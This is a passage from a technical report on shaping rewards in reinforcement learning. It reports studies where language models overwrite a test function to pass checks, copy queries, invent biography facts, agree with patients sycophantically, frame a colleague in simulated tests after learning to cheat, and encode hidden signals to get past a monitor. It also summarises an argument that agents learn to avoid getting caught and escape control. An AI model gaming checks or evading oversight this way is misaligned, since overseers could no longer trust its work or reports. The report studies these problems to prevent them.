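On MATH, learning from wrong answers alone raised accuracy almost as much as GRPO did and left Pass@256 unchanged. Learning from correct answers alone lowered Pass@256 by 5.7 points, because training kept raising the probability of solutions the model had already found and lowering the probability of others. The AIME results for 256 attempts are much less certain, because that test has only 30 problems and the gap between 50.0% and 53.3% is a single problem.

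The contrast with MysteryPath has two likely causes. An agent in MysteryPath could avoid the penalty by staying on a safe square, whereas the language model had to give an answer and received −1 for any wrong one. The model also began with a good chance of writing a correct solution, so penalising wrong answers shifted probability towards correct ones. Negative rewards would help much less if the model almost never produced a correct solution.

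These experiments penalised errors on problems that could be checked reliably. They don't show that penalising a shortcut preserves variety when the shortcut detector also flags honest work.

### Copying a search query

A shortcut can be as simple as leaving the input unchanged. In *SAGE*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to rewrite search queries so that a retrieval program would find better documents. The reward was NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten results.

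On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the original queries scored 0.663 and the untrained model's rewrites scored 0.637. Copying the query therefore worked better, on average, than trying to improve it. When the researchers reproduced earlier training methods, models tended to settle on copying. One method, DeepRetrieval, scored 0.3676 on a set of medical queries, almost the same as the original queries' 0.3677.

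Earlier work had told the model to leave a query unchanged if it could not find a better one. Wang and colleagues responded by replacing this instruction with a prompt that encouraged rewriting. They also subtracted a fixed penalty whenever the output was identical to the original query. The table shows the results of their test on HotpotQA.

| Version | NDCG@10 | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that allows copying | 0.671 | 50.9% |
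| Prompt that encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| The same prompt with a penalty of 0.02 | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new prompt accounts for the whole improvement in search results. The penalty removed nearly all the remaining copies, but the score fell by 0.002. Wang and colleagues suggest that some queries could not be improved, so forcing a change made them worse, though a drop this small could also be due to chance. They call an explicit penalty necessary, but they did not test one without the new prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what the penalty would do alone.

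The size of the penalty is uncertain, since the text gives 0.05 and the results table gives 0.02. Both are close to 0.027, the average advantage of an original query over an untrained rewrite. The detector flags only exact matches, so a model could avoid the penalty by changing one unimportant word.

### Penalties, discarded answers and prompts

*Steering RL Training*, published in December 2025, compares penalties with two alternatives on a coding task. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on 992 problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They told the model in the prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution. Because of a loophole, if the model wrote its own run_tests(), that version replaced the real one.

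Before training, the model used or attempted this shortcut in 0.09% of its answers. It discovered the shortcut within about 80 to 100 training steps, and by the end of training it was exploiting the shortcut in 79% of its answers to test problems. In another 14%, it solved the problem but also replaced the test function.

In one version of the training, the researchers applied a penalty of 3, equal to the reward for passing the tests, to answers that a detector flagged. In another, they discarded flagged answers so that the model learned nothing from them. They ran each version three times with several detectors, including a probe (a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity) and a judge (another language model).

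| Detector and its accuracy during training | With a penalty | With flagged answers discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect, 100% | about 0% of answers used the shortcut | 0.9% of answers used the shortcut |
| Probe, about 80% | no run learned the shortcut | one run in three learned it |
| Language-model judge, about 50% | no run ended above 20% | two runs in three learned it |

Penalising the shortcut suppressed it better than discarding answers that used it, because a penalty makes the shortcut less likely, while discarding an answer leaves its probability unchanged. Even with a perfect detector, discarding didn't stop the model from rewriting the test function in otherwise correct answers, and it did so more often as training went on. Discarding can also backfire if the detector flags many honest answers. In one run, the probe flagged more than half of all answers, so the few shortcuts it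 missed made up a large part of the rest.

Penalties harmed legitimate problem-solving more than discarding did. With equally accurate detectors, models trained with discarding solved 2.3 percentage points more problems. GRPO gives the whole answer one reward, so penalising a false alarm lowers the probability of everything in the answer, including sound code. But with a perfect detector, both methods produced models that were better at programming than those trained without the loophole. The researchers were surprised by this and could not explain it.

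Accuracy is a poor summary of a detector's performance. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of the shortcuts. Most of its mistakes were false alarms, which hurt coding performance but did little to keep the model using the shortcut.

#### A penalty that was too small

One penalty run failed with an artificial detector that gave the right verdict 90% of the time. A caught shortcut earned 0.5 and a missed one earned 3.5, for an average of

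0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

Most wrong answers earned 0.5, so the shortcut was still better than failing. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1.

Whether an honest attempt earns more than the shortcut depends on the model's skill. If the model solves 35% of the problems and the detector wrongly flags 10% of its attempts, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25, well above the shortcut's 0.8. At the start of training, the model solved about 20% of the problems, which makes an honest attempt worth about 0.8 too. The penalty of 3 was therefore only large enough to make the two equal when the model was most likely to learn the shortcut.

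A detector with 70% accuracy should have done much worse by the same calculation, but none of its three penalty runs ended with the shortcut in more than 20% of answers. The shortcut was so rare at first that each run's result depended heavily on whether the detector happened to miss the first few cases. Three runs are too few to rank detectors with such similar results.

#### Asking for the shortcut during training

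The third method, inoculation prompting, adds a request to exploit the loophole during training and removes the request afterwards. The model is meant to link the shortcut to the request instead of learning it as a general habit. In *Steering RL Training*, some models rarely used the shortcut without the request, while others had learned it almost completely. The prompt that protected best against the shortcut also reduced coding performance the most.

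*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* adds a training penalty when the model's token predictions for the prompt text drift away from those of the original model. The penalty does not apply to the answer, and the reward and prompt stay unchanged. Across three tasks, this kept shortcuts below 3%, compared with up to 100% under standard training. The method needs no shortcut detector, which would be a large advantage if the result holds in other tasks.

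### Penalty size and task difficulty

Wong and colleagues extended the coding experiment to ten runs for each version and doubled the length of training to 400 steps. Most runs learned the shortcut despite a penalty from a probe or a judge. The new probe was trained on examples from outside the coding task, whereas the earlier one was trained on shortcuts in the same kind of problem. The extra training also gave the models more time to find answers that the detectors missed. Penalising what a detector finds in a model's written reasoning can likewise teach the model to hide a shortcut instead of giving it up.

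The researchers tried penalties of 1.5, 3 and 6, which are 0.5, 1 and 2 times the reward for a correct program. The smallest did nothing to prevent the shortcut. This is expected, because a shortcut still earned 2 after being caught, while an honest attempt earned about 1.1 at the model's starting skill level.

Larger penalties and more sensitive detectors suppressed the shortcut more often, but some of these runs failed in another way. When the penalty was 6 and increased with the detector's confidence, 40% of runs produced models that wrote almost only wrong programs. Wong and colleagues link this to the models adapting to the detector. GRPO's normalisation may also have contributed, because a penalty of 6 can give wrong answers a positive advantage. Models can then avoid the penalty by writing wrong programs, much as a walking robot can avoid penalties by standing still.

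#### Easier problems

Wong and colleagues also mixed easier problems into the training set, keeping its size the same. The model could initially solve 20% of the hard set, 38% of the medium one and 49% of the easy one. Without a detector, every run on the hard set learned the shortcut, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set. The easy-set runs that did learn it took about 70 steps longer to do so. The models trained on easier problems also solved about four percentage points more of the test problems.

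On the easy set, the shortcut still earned more reward than honest solutions, so a perfect learner would have used it. Easier problems helped because the model received reward for honest solutions before it found the loophole. The model's failure to learn the most rewarding strategy therefore benefits the designer, but that benefit could disappear with longer training. To check, Wong and colleagues doubled the easy runs to 800 steps and found only minor differences.

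#### Two other tasks

In a second task, a model answered medical questions in which the patient suggested a diagnosis. Half the suggestions were right. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with a doctor's reference answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a patient who was wrong.

A model that always agrees with the patient earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average, so a model that ignores the patient has to be right about three quarters of the time to match it. For a less capable model, agreement may be the better choice until its medical knowledge improves, although Wong and colleagues describe constant agreement as a poor strategy because correct answers earn more.

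In a third task, the model wrote short biographies and earned reward for the number of facts, their accuracy and the quality of the writing. It learned to add false details, because the gain from more facts outweighed the loss of accuracy.

Wong and colleagues then combined several improvements. They made the detectors more sensitive, replaced hard tasks with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. For the probe, they also discarded flagged answers instead of penalising them.

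| Task and detector | Change in unwanted answers, compared with no detector |
|---|---|
| Medical questions, probe | −22.4 points |
| Medical questions, judge | −23.2 points |
| Biographies, probe | −9 points |
| Biographies, judge | −86.2 points |

In the medical task, both detectors reduced unwanted agreement to the level of a model trained without the faulty reward. The biography probe did poorly because it caught only about 30% of the false biographies that emerged during training, compared with 68% in its own training data. For that probe, easier tasks and discarding made the results slightly worse, so the improvements don't automatically transfer between tasks.

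### What else a model learns from shortcuts

Learning a shortcut in a coding exercise can change how a model behaves elsewhere. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models which learned to exploit coding tasks became more willing to deceive people and sabotage work. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists three measures that worked in that study: preventing the shortcut, varied safety training and inoculation prompting. *Steering RL Training* adds that penalties based on a perfect detector limited the spread of bad behaviour.

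Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the main effect. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating, and the prompt hinted at how to do so. They then put the model in simulated situations unrelated to coding. In one, it worked as a trading assistant and could gain influence by framing a colleague for a breach of financial rules.

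The misalignment score combines these results, and a higher score is worse. Models that learned the shortcut scored higher than models trained on a repaired version of the task. Inoculation prompting brought the score back to about the level of models that had never learned to cheat, although the inoculated models still cheated on the coding problems. *Steering RL Training* used the same technique to try to stop the shortcut itself, and it was unreliable. Designers who use inoculation prompting should decide whether they need to reduce misalignment or stop the shortcut.

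Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's attitude to reward hacking before it learned the shortcut, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find faults. The model then spoke approvingly of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned the shortcut, its misalignment scores were higher (0.37 to 0.55 across four runs) than in runs without the documents (0.25 to 0.36 across five runs). A model's stated opinion of a shortcut is therefore weak evidence of what it will learn from using one.

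Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) got less alarming results when they repeated the Anthropic experiment with the open models Olmo-3 and GPT-OSS in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Misalignment rates were low on every test except the one about framing a colleague. Jose and Stastny note that inoculation prompting had no measurable benefit, but Golechha and colleagues agreed in a discussion of the work that the low rates and wide error bars made the prompting results hard to interpret.

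The prompt's wording may also matter. Jose's *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment generalization?* (2026) found that complex traits require detailed prompts, which is a problem for a designer who has only a general idea of what might go wrong.

Models can also carry shortcuts over to other tasks without any wider change in their character. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that cheating learned in reinforcement learning spread to unfamiliar kinds of problem. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tested for this kind of spread with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. After fine-tuning on some exploits, GPT-OSS models used others more often, but Qwen models did so only when explicitly asked to cheat. Both comparisons of penalties used Qwen3-4B, so they may understate how readily a shortcut spreads in other models.

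### Penalties on length and tool calls

Developers also penalise behaviour that is only sometimes wasteful. A model may search for a fact it already knows, or write pages of reasoning about a simple sum. But some tasks require many searches and long reasoning, so penalising every tool call or token also penalises useful work.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) tested a small penalty on models that had already learned to use tools. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, minus 0.05 for each tool call up to a limit of 16, and a wrong answer earned −1. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the average number of calls during training fell from 6.83 to 2.77. Accuracy on three mathematics tests fell by 1.1% in this model and rose by 0.9% in a 32-billion-parameter model.

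A designer can check such a penalty by calculating how much accuracy each call must add. Let s₀ be the model's accuracy without tools and s₁ its accuracy with n calls. Using the tools is worthwhile when

s₁ − s₀ > 0.025 × n × s₁.

If accuracy with tools is 80%, four calls must raise it by more than 8 percentage points, and 16 calls by more than 32. The limit matters most for long tasks, because without it a correct answer that took more than 40 calls would earn less than a wrong one.

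The average size of a penalty can be a misleading guide to its effect when training compares answers within a group. Suppose all 16 answers to an easy question are correct, and half use two calls and half use four. Their rewards are 0.9 and 0.8, which GRPO turns into advantages of +1 and −1. A penalty ten times smaller would give the same advantages. If eight of the 16 answers were wrong, and the correct ones were still split evenly between two and four calls, the correct answers would have advantages of 1.05 and 0.95, so training would reinforce them almost equally.

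Even a tiny penalty pushes the model strongly towards making fewer calls on questions it always gets right. This is useful if the calls are unnecessary, but the model may then make fewer calls on harder questions too.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) describes a similar danger with length penalties. It notes that only differences in reward within a group matter, and that a penalty can make some correct answers much less likely. Accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs to solve the problem. A designer tracking only average length might see steady progress until then.

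*Learning When Not to Act* (2026) warns that strong penalties early in training can teach a model to avoid tools altogether before it has learned when they help. The walking robots that stood still had the same problem.

Several methods try to penalise only the excess. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) allows the model 50% more calls than a reference solution uses before any penalty applies, so a task that needs four calls has a budget of six. The budget counts individual calls, so a model isn't penalised for correctly making three at once. Some limit is needed because the main reward depends on how many of the reference calls the model makes, so without a penalty extra guesses could raise the reward but never lower it.

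*LightSearcher* (2025) records the fewest searches that have produced a sufficiently good answer to a question and reduces the reward for using more, so it needs no fixed reference solution. It applies this penalty only to questions that the model can answer from its own knowledge. If the training program classifies the questions correctly, the model can search without penalty when it needs to.

A penalty can also depend on the model's performance. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, describes one that adjusts the length penalty during training according to the model's accuracy. Another method states a target length in the prompt and penalises departures from it, so the designer can ask for longer reasoning on harder tasks.

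## Choosing a method other than a fixed penalty

A fixed penalty needs a reliable way to detect the tempting behaviour and a size that deters it without stopping the agent from trying. Sometimes no size does both. The alternatives below differ mainly in what the designer has to know.

| Method | What the designer needs | What it guarantees | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the temptation | Control over the environment or its rewards | The behaviour earns nothing in training | The behaviour is also useful, or the temptation returns later |
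| Limit how often it occurs | A detector and an acceptable rate | In theory, an average rate within the limit | The penalty oscillates, or the agent cannot meet the limit |
| Rank avoidance above everything else | A detector and a ranking of aims | No reward can justify an extra violation | Every route to the goal carries some risk |
| Fit the reward to the agent's limits | A simulator and a measure of success | Nothing outside the environments searched | The agent or the environment changes |
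| Adapt the reward to the learner | A good policy to teach from | The best policy stays the same | Nobody knows a good policy, or changing rewards disrupt learning |
| Treat the written reward as evidence | The environment the designer had in mind | Nothing formal, but the agent avoids what it cannot judge | The temptation was there when the designer wrote the reward |
| Train on immediate reward plus approval | An overseer who can judge each step | Training gives no incentive to set up later reward hacks | The hack takes one step, or the best plan looks wrong to the overseer |

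### Removing the temptation

A designer can delete the tempting reward, block the action that collects it or change the environment. In the corridor, deleting the left-hand reward of 5 has the same effect as a penalty of exactly 5, which is enough for any agent with some chance of reaching the goal. But if the left-hand square still ends the episode, an agent that moves at random will finish there ten times out of eleven. The agent no longer learns to go left from those episodes, but it doesn't learn how to reach the goal from them either.

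A wall in front of the left-hand square removes the specification problem and also makes exploration easier. With the wall in place and no time limit on episodes, every random walk reaches the goal, after 460 steps on average.

A designer can remove a tempting reward if they control it and the task doesn't need it. In CoastRunners, stopping the targets from reappearing would have removed the reward for staying in the lagoon. In the coding task with the run_tests() loophole, the designer could run the real tests somewhere the model cannot overwrite them. The tempting reward is harder to remove in NetHack, because killing monsters is part of playing well and agents would have very little to learn from without that reward.

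Blocking individual actions also becomes harder as the agent's options grow. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a data-centre agent limited to a safe range of settings and a computer-use agent that cannot permanently delete files. Both restrictions are sensible, but the designer must know which actions are dangerous, and most real environments offer many ways to bring about the same result.

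An agent trained behind the wall never learns anything about the square beyond it. If the wall later comes down and the agent has stopped learning, it will probably still walk right from its usual starting square, but it may do anything from a square it never visited in training. If the agent is still learning, a single visit to the left-hand square can bring the original problem back. Removing the temptation is therefore safest when it will also be absent in use. Otherwise, the designer should test the agent with the temptation restored, starting it from many different squares.

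### Limiting how often the behaviour occurs

It is often easier to say how often a behaviour may occur than how much reward it should cost. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit d and looks for a policy π that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where J_R is the expected return and J_C is the expected number of violations. The Lagrangian method turns the limit back into a penalty, λ, which the training program adjusts after each batch of episodes:

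λ ← max(0, λ + α(observed rate − d)).

With a limit of 1, an observed rate of 4 and a step size α of 0.1, the penalty λ rises by 0.1 × (4 − 1) = 0.3 per update. If the rate falls to 0, λ drops by 0.1 per update. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a learned penalty for violating the constraint and notes that algorithms such as PPO need only small changes to use it.

These numbers fit a corridor agent that goes left in all four episodes of a batch when the designer allows only one such violation. Starting from 0, the penalty reaches 1.2 after four updates, which is above the break-even penalty of 1.03 for a competent agent. If the agent adapts immediately, it then goes to the goal every time, and the penalty falls to 1.0, where going left is again the better choice. The next batch has four violations, which raises the penalty to 1.3. This cycle repeats every four batches. The agent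 averages exactly one violation per batch and so meets the limit, but all four violations in each cycle occur in a single batch.

Slow learning makes the swings larger. If the agent takes ten more updates to change its behaviour, the penalty climbs to 4.2 and then takes 32 updates to fall back below the break-even value. All that time, the agent trains under a larger penalty than necessary.

The method also fails if the agent cannot stay within the limit while pursuing the goal. If a clumsy agent averages 1.5 accidental violations when the limit is 1, the penalty rises by 0.05 per update and reaches 50 after 1,000 updates. By then the agent may have stopped pursuing the goal, since standing still meets the limit. A constraint sets the size of the penalty automatically, but it still depends on the detector and doesn't help the agent find the goal.

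#### Oscillation in deep learning

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) compared an automatically adjusted penalty with several fixed ones on simulated robots that had to limit the torque in their joints. A fixed penalty that suited one robot could fail on another. Robots with high returns needed larger penalties, which could ruin the performance of robots with low returns. The break-even formula predicts this, because the penalty has to match the size of the rewards it competes with.

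Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found that the standard update for adjusting the penalty automatically oscillates and overshoots, so agents violate the constraint during training. They compare it to integral control in engineering, which responds to the accumulated total of past errors. They added one term that depends on the current violation rate and another that depends on how that rate is changing. In the corridor, a coefficient of 0.2 on the first term would cut the penalty by 0.8 as soon as violations fell from 4 to 0. The method achieved the best results at the time in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, and was less sensitive to its settings than the standard update.

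However, a designer who adopts a constraint to avoid tuning one penalty may have to tune several numbers instead. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) warns that a large step size for λ causes oscillation and a small one slows learning, and that each of the three coefficients in the engineering version can harm performance if it is too large.

Researchers are still working on the problem. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. It reports less oscillation, but only in simulation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies using a neural network to calculate a separate λ for each state. The network tends to make the oscillation worse and can penalise safe places near hazards. As a remedy, the paper proposes adding a term that responds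 to violations immediately.

### Strict priorities

With any finite penalty, a large enough reward makes the behaviour worthwhile. A strict priority ordering, called lexicographic, prevents this. The agent first looks for the policies with the fewest violations, then chooses the one among them with the highest return. In the corridor, standing still and walking to the goal both avoid the left-hand square, but walking to the goal has the higher return, so the agent does that. The algorithm can estimate violations and returns separately, so the return estimates don't have to include a penalty of 180,000.

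A strict ordering causes difficulty when every useful policy carries some risk. In the earlier example, the agent slipped onto a penalised square on 5% of its trips to the goal. When there was no safer route, it gave up the goal only if the fixed penalty was above about 72. Under a strict ordering, it gives up the goal however small the risk and however valuable the goal.

Exact ties are also rare when an agent has to estimate its violation rates. Suppose two policies have estimated rates of 0.0010 and 0.0012. The difference may be noise, but the agent must choose the first policy even if the second earns ten times as much reward. A designer can make the ordering usable by treating all policies within, say, 0.01 of the lowest rate as tied, but this also lets the agent accept a slightly higher violation rate for more reward, much as a constraint does.

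### Rewards for agents with limits

A penalty makes the training reward different from the measure the designer would use to score the agent. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) argues that designers should often make the two differ deliberately, even when they can write down exactly what they want. If an agent plans only a few steps ahead, remembers little or has a faulty model of its environment, a different reward can make up for the limitation. The penalty in the corridor makes up for the agent discounting the goal too heavily.

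In their first experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms on a grid of nine squares, divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm lies at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of another. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird plans a fixed number of steps ahead. A worm can be up to eight steps away, so a bird that plans fewer than eight steps ahead often finds no reward in any of its plans and moves at random.

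Sorg and colleagues added a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently in its current state. At each planning depth, they searched for the best combination of this reward and the reward for eating. The added reward made no difference to a bird that did not plan at all or to one that planned eight steps ahead. At the depths in between, it improved the results, in some cases by at least as much as planning two steps further ahead would have.

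In the second experiment, the bird had no limit on how far ahead it could plan, but it could see a worm only when it was on the worm's square.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Moves at random | 6.0 |
| Trained on the designer's own reward | 0.0086 |
| Trained on the best reward found | 74.5 |
| Remembers which corridors it has checked | 115.3 |

With the designer's reward, the bird ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, far fewer than it would have found by wandering. The best reward gave eating a weight of only 0.147 and recency a weight of 0.989, so the agent was trained mostly on something the designer didn't care about. Because the worms kept moving, the recency bonus also had to be permanent, unlike an exploration bonus for a fixed goal.

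In a third experiment, the best reward was close to a penalty on a tempting short cut. The direct route between two worm sites passed through a dark room of two squares that the bird could not tell apart. With the designer's reward, the bird kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 13.8 worms per 1,000 steps. The best reward heavily penalised places where the bird's predictions were often wrong, with a weight of −0.963 compared with 0.267 for eating. The bird then went the long way round and ate 89.5 worms, close to the 90.3 for the best agent that avoided the room. When the researchers rounded the weights and used them in another environment, where a fan blew the bird back, it ate 80.1 worms, compared with 33.5 under the designer's reward.

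That penalty needed no list of bad places, which is an advantage over the detectors in earlier sections. But Sorg and colleagues found the weights by simulating many agents, so a designer needs a simulator and a measure of success. They also conjecture that an agent with no limits would gain nothing from a different reward. The designer should therefore recheck a reward that compensates for an agent's weakness when the agent improves.

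#### Rewards that adapt to the learner

An agent's weaknesses change as it learns, so a designer might want the reward to change too. In *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024) propose EXPADARD, in which a teacher chooses a new reward function at intervals during training. The teacher has a good target policy and can observe the learner's current policy. Each new reward function must leave the best policy unchanged and can have a simple form, such as one set of rewards for a whole block of squares.

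Within those restrictions, the teacher chooses the rewards that should improve the learner most. For each action, the method multiplies two differences: how much better the action is than the learner's average choice, as judged by the target policy, and how much more reward it would receive than the average choice would. The method then weights this product by how often the learner and the target policy visit the state, and by the square of the probability that the learner takes the action.

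When several states have to share a reward, the method gives priority to states where the learner is undecided over states where it has already settled on a tempting behaviour. Suppose there are two actions, the right one is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and the teacher is considering rewards of 1 and −1. Ignoring how often the state occurs, the score is 0.25 for a learner that chooses each action half the time, but only 0.03 for one that chooses correctly either 90% or 10% of the time.

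Devidze and colleagues tested EXPADARD on a grid of four rooms and on a line where the agent had to pick up a key before reaching the goal. Learners reached good policies much faster than with the original reward or with a reward the teacher designed once and never changed. The advantage was larger for a group of learners that started with different bad habits, such as often taking the wrong action at doorways. In both tasks only the goal gave a reward, so the results don't show how well the method works when another reward competes with the goal. Devidze and colleagues also note that changing the rewards during training could make learning unstable.

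The method needs a good policy before training starts, and a designer who has one could train the agent to imitate it instead. The method is more useful when the learner can't copy the policy directly, as in Devidze and colleagues' example of people learning from educational games.

#### Incentives for people

In *Overcoming Temptation*, Mozer and colleagues designed incentives to help people resist temptation. They modelled people as agents who discount the future, prefer to avoid effort and vary in willpower. They fitted the model to players of an online game about waiting in queues for points, then used it to choose bonuses for individual players, which improved the players' decisions.

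In *Cognitive prostheses for goal achievement*, Lieder and colleagues (2019) used potential-based shaping to convert the long-term value of each step towards a goal into points awarded immediately. In four experiments, the points helped people make better decisions and procrastinate less. People can ignore points, which a reinforcement-learning agent can't do with its training reward, so these results are an analogy and not evidence about artificial agents.

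### Treating the reward as evidence

Sometimes the designer doesn't know about a temptation in advance. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wants. In its example, a designer tests a robot on grass and dirt and forgets that it might meet lava. The written reward gives no useful evidence about lava, because any value for lava would have produced the same behaviour in the tests.

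The robot calculates which true rewards could explain the written one. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a given reward if it leads to good behaviour in the training environment:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the value, under the true reward, of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β measures how reliable the designer is. From this the robot infers a range of possible true rewards. It then plans for the worst case in that range.

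Suppose the designer tested only the right-hand side of the corridor, and the robot later finds a new square on the left. If values of −5, 0 and 5 for that square all fit the written reward equally well, the robot plans as if the value were −5 and stays away, without anyone having to set a penalty.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a small grid world. The training maps contained grass, dirt and a target, while 5% of each test map was lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often crossed the lava, and one that used their method crossed it far less often. They also tested a kind of reward hacking, in which two sensors agreed about the terrain in training but disagreed in the test. With their method, the robot chose a target on which both sensors agreed. The task was harder for every method when the robot first had to classify each square as grass, dirt or target,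 because it could mistake lava for the target.

Planning for the worst case makes a robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer instead. Their method also has to solve a planning problem during each inference, which limits it to simple environments. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of measured features.

A more serious limit for this report's problem is that the method assumes the reward leads to good behaviour in the environment where the designer developed it. The CoastRunners lagoon was in the game from the start, so a robot using this method would have concluded that the designer wanted it to circle there. The method therefore suits temptations that first appear after training, and a designer who sees one during training has to change the reward.

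### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

In Inverse Reward Design, the agent still plans ahead. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) removes the training incentive to plan ahead and relies on an overseer for foresight. Farquhar and colleagues designed it to prevent multi-step reward hacks that the overseer may not recognise.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action for its immediate reward plus the expected reward from everything that follows. MONA trains the agent to choose the action with the highest

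r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. This is like setting the discount factor to 0 and having the overseer add the value of the future. The agent gains nothing in training from a step that sets up a later hack, unless the overseer approves of that step.

In the corridor, an overseer who knows the way can approve of every step to the right. At the start, neither reward is one step away, so the agent follows the approval and walks to the goal. But MONA doesn't remove temptations that give their reward within a single step. If the agent begins on the square beside the left-hand reward, it can collect 5 at once, and the approval for moving right would have to be worth more than 5 to prevent this.

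#### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same rewards for both. In the first experiment, a version of the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program that had to pass them. An evaluator rewarded the tests for correctness but not for thoroughness. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests that a poor program could pass. It earned more reward than the MONA model, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests.

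In the second experiment, an ordinary model and a MONA model each rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to accept them using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, and both models learned to avoid the penalty almost completely. But the ordinary model described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and its decisions depended on the difference. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's did not change.

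Here the penalty hid the behaviour instead of preventing it. A designer who checked only the monitor's output would have thought both models were equally fair.

The third experiment was a grid where the agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. Each box earned 1, each step subtracted 0.01, and a camera ended the episode when it recorded a box going in. The agent could score with both boxes by using one to block the camera. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to do this, while agents that optimised one step at a time with good approval pushed in a single box. When the researchers added noise to the approval, agents needed to optimise over more steps to complete the task at all. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons were long enough for agents to complete the task but too short for them to learn the hack. A designer would still have to find such a horizon without knowing what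 the hack is.

#### What MONA costs

The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In another version of the loan task, the researchers calculated approval by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking the result. The model being trained then learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy through the tone of its summary, and the reward hack returned.

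This independence limits what the agent can learn about long-horizon goals. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that at first looked like a mistake to top players. An overseer who predicted the value of each move would probably not have approved of it. MONA can still improve on imitation, because judging a good step is often easier than thinking of one. But if the designer doesn't know what progress looks like, the agent can't learn from the approval how to reach the goal.

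In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues suggested improving detection first and using MONA only where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time.

### Rewards based only on outward behaviour

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Byrnes (2025) argues more broadly against relying on penalties. He calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and their effects. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is the same as a penalty for being caught lying. Since some lies will escape detection and bring rewards, he argues, an advanced agent will learn to avoid getting caught rather than to avoid lying. He expects such an agent to cooperate only until it can safely escape control. His argument mainly concerns future AI with human-like general abilities, though he thinks it also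 applies to language models if most of their competence comes from reinforcement learning.

Developers can give an agent false opportunities to misbehave and penalise it when it takes them. Byrnes concludes that these opportunities are useful as a check but cannot be the main way to shape what an agent aims for. He compares the agent to a prisoner who, after being punished for several failed escapes, knows more about which attempts fail but still leaves if a riot opens the gates.

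The discussion below Byrnes's essay contains three replies:

- Rewards cover a limited period, so training should reinforce only misbehaviour that pays off within it. Byrnes answers that people make plans far longer than any period over which they have been rewarded, and he expects future AI to do the same.
- A monitor doesn't have to be perfect, only good enough that the agent cannot exploit it systematically. Byrnes replies that his claim is about what the agent would do if it were sure of escaping detection, even if it never gets the chance.
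- A reward that also examines the agent's internal activity could fail in the same way, because an agent might learn to produce the right internal signals. Byrnes partly agrees, and says that his argument applies to at least some rewards of this kind.

He rejects MONA mainly because he thinks it would make the agent too weak. He adds that an agent trained for short-term aims could still develop long-term ones by accident.

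Much of the disagreement depends on whether the agent can predict when it will be caught. The gridworld agents that took the shortcut only when the supervisor was absent fit the pattern Byrnes describes, but they could observe whether the supervisor was there. Without that cue, a large enough penalty would have deterred them. Byrnes expects very capable agents to find clues that their designers missed. In the loan experiment, a language model learned to avoid one particular monitor, but this doesn't show that the model would try to escape control.
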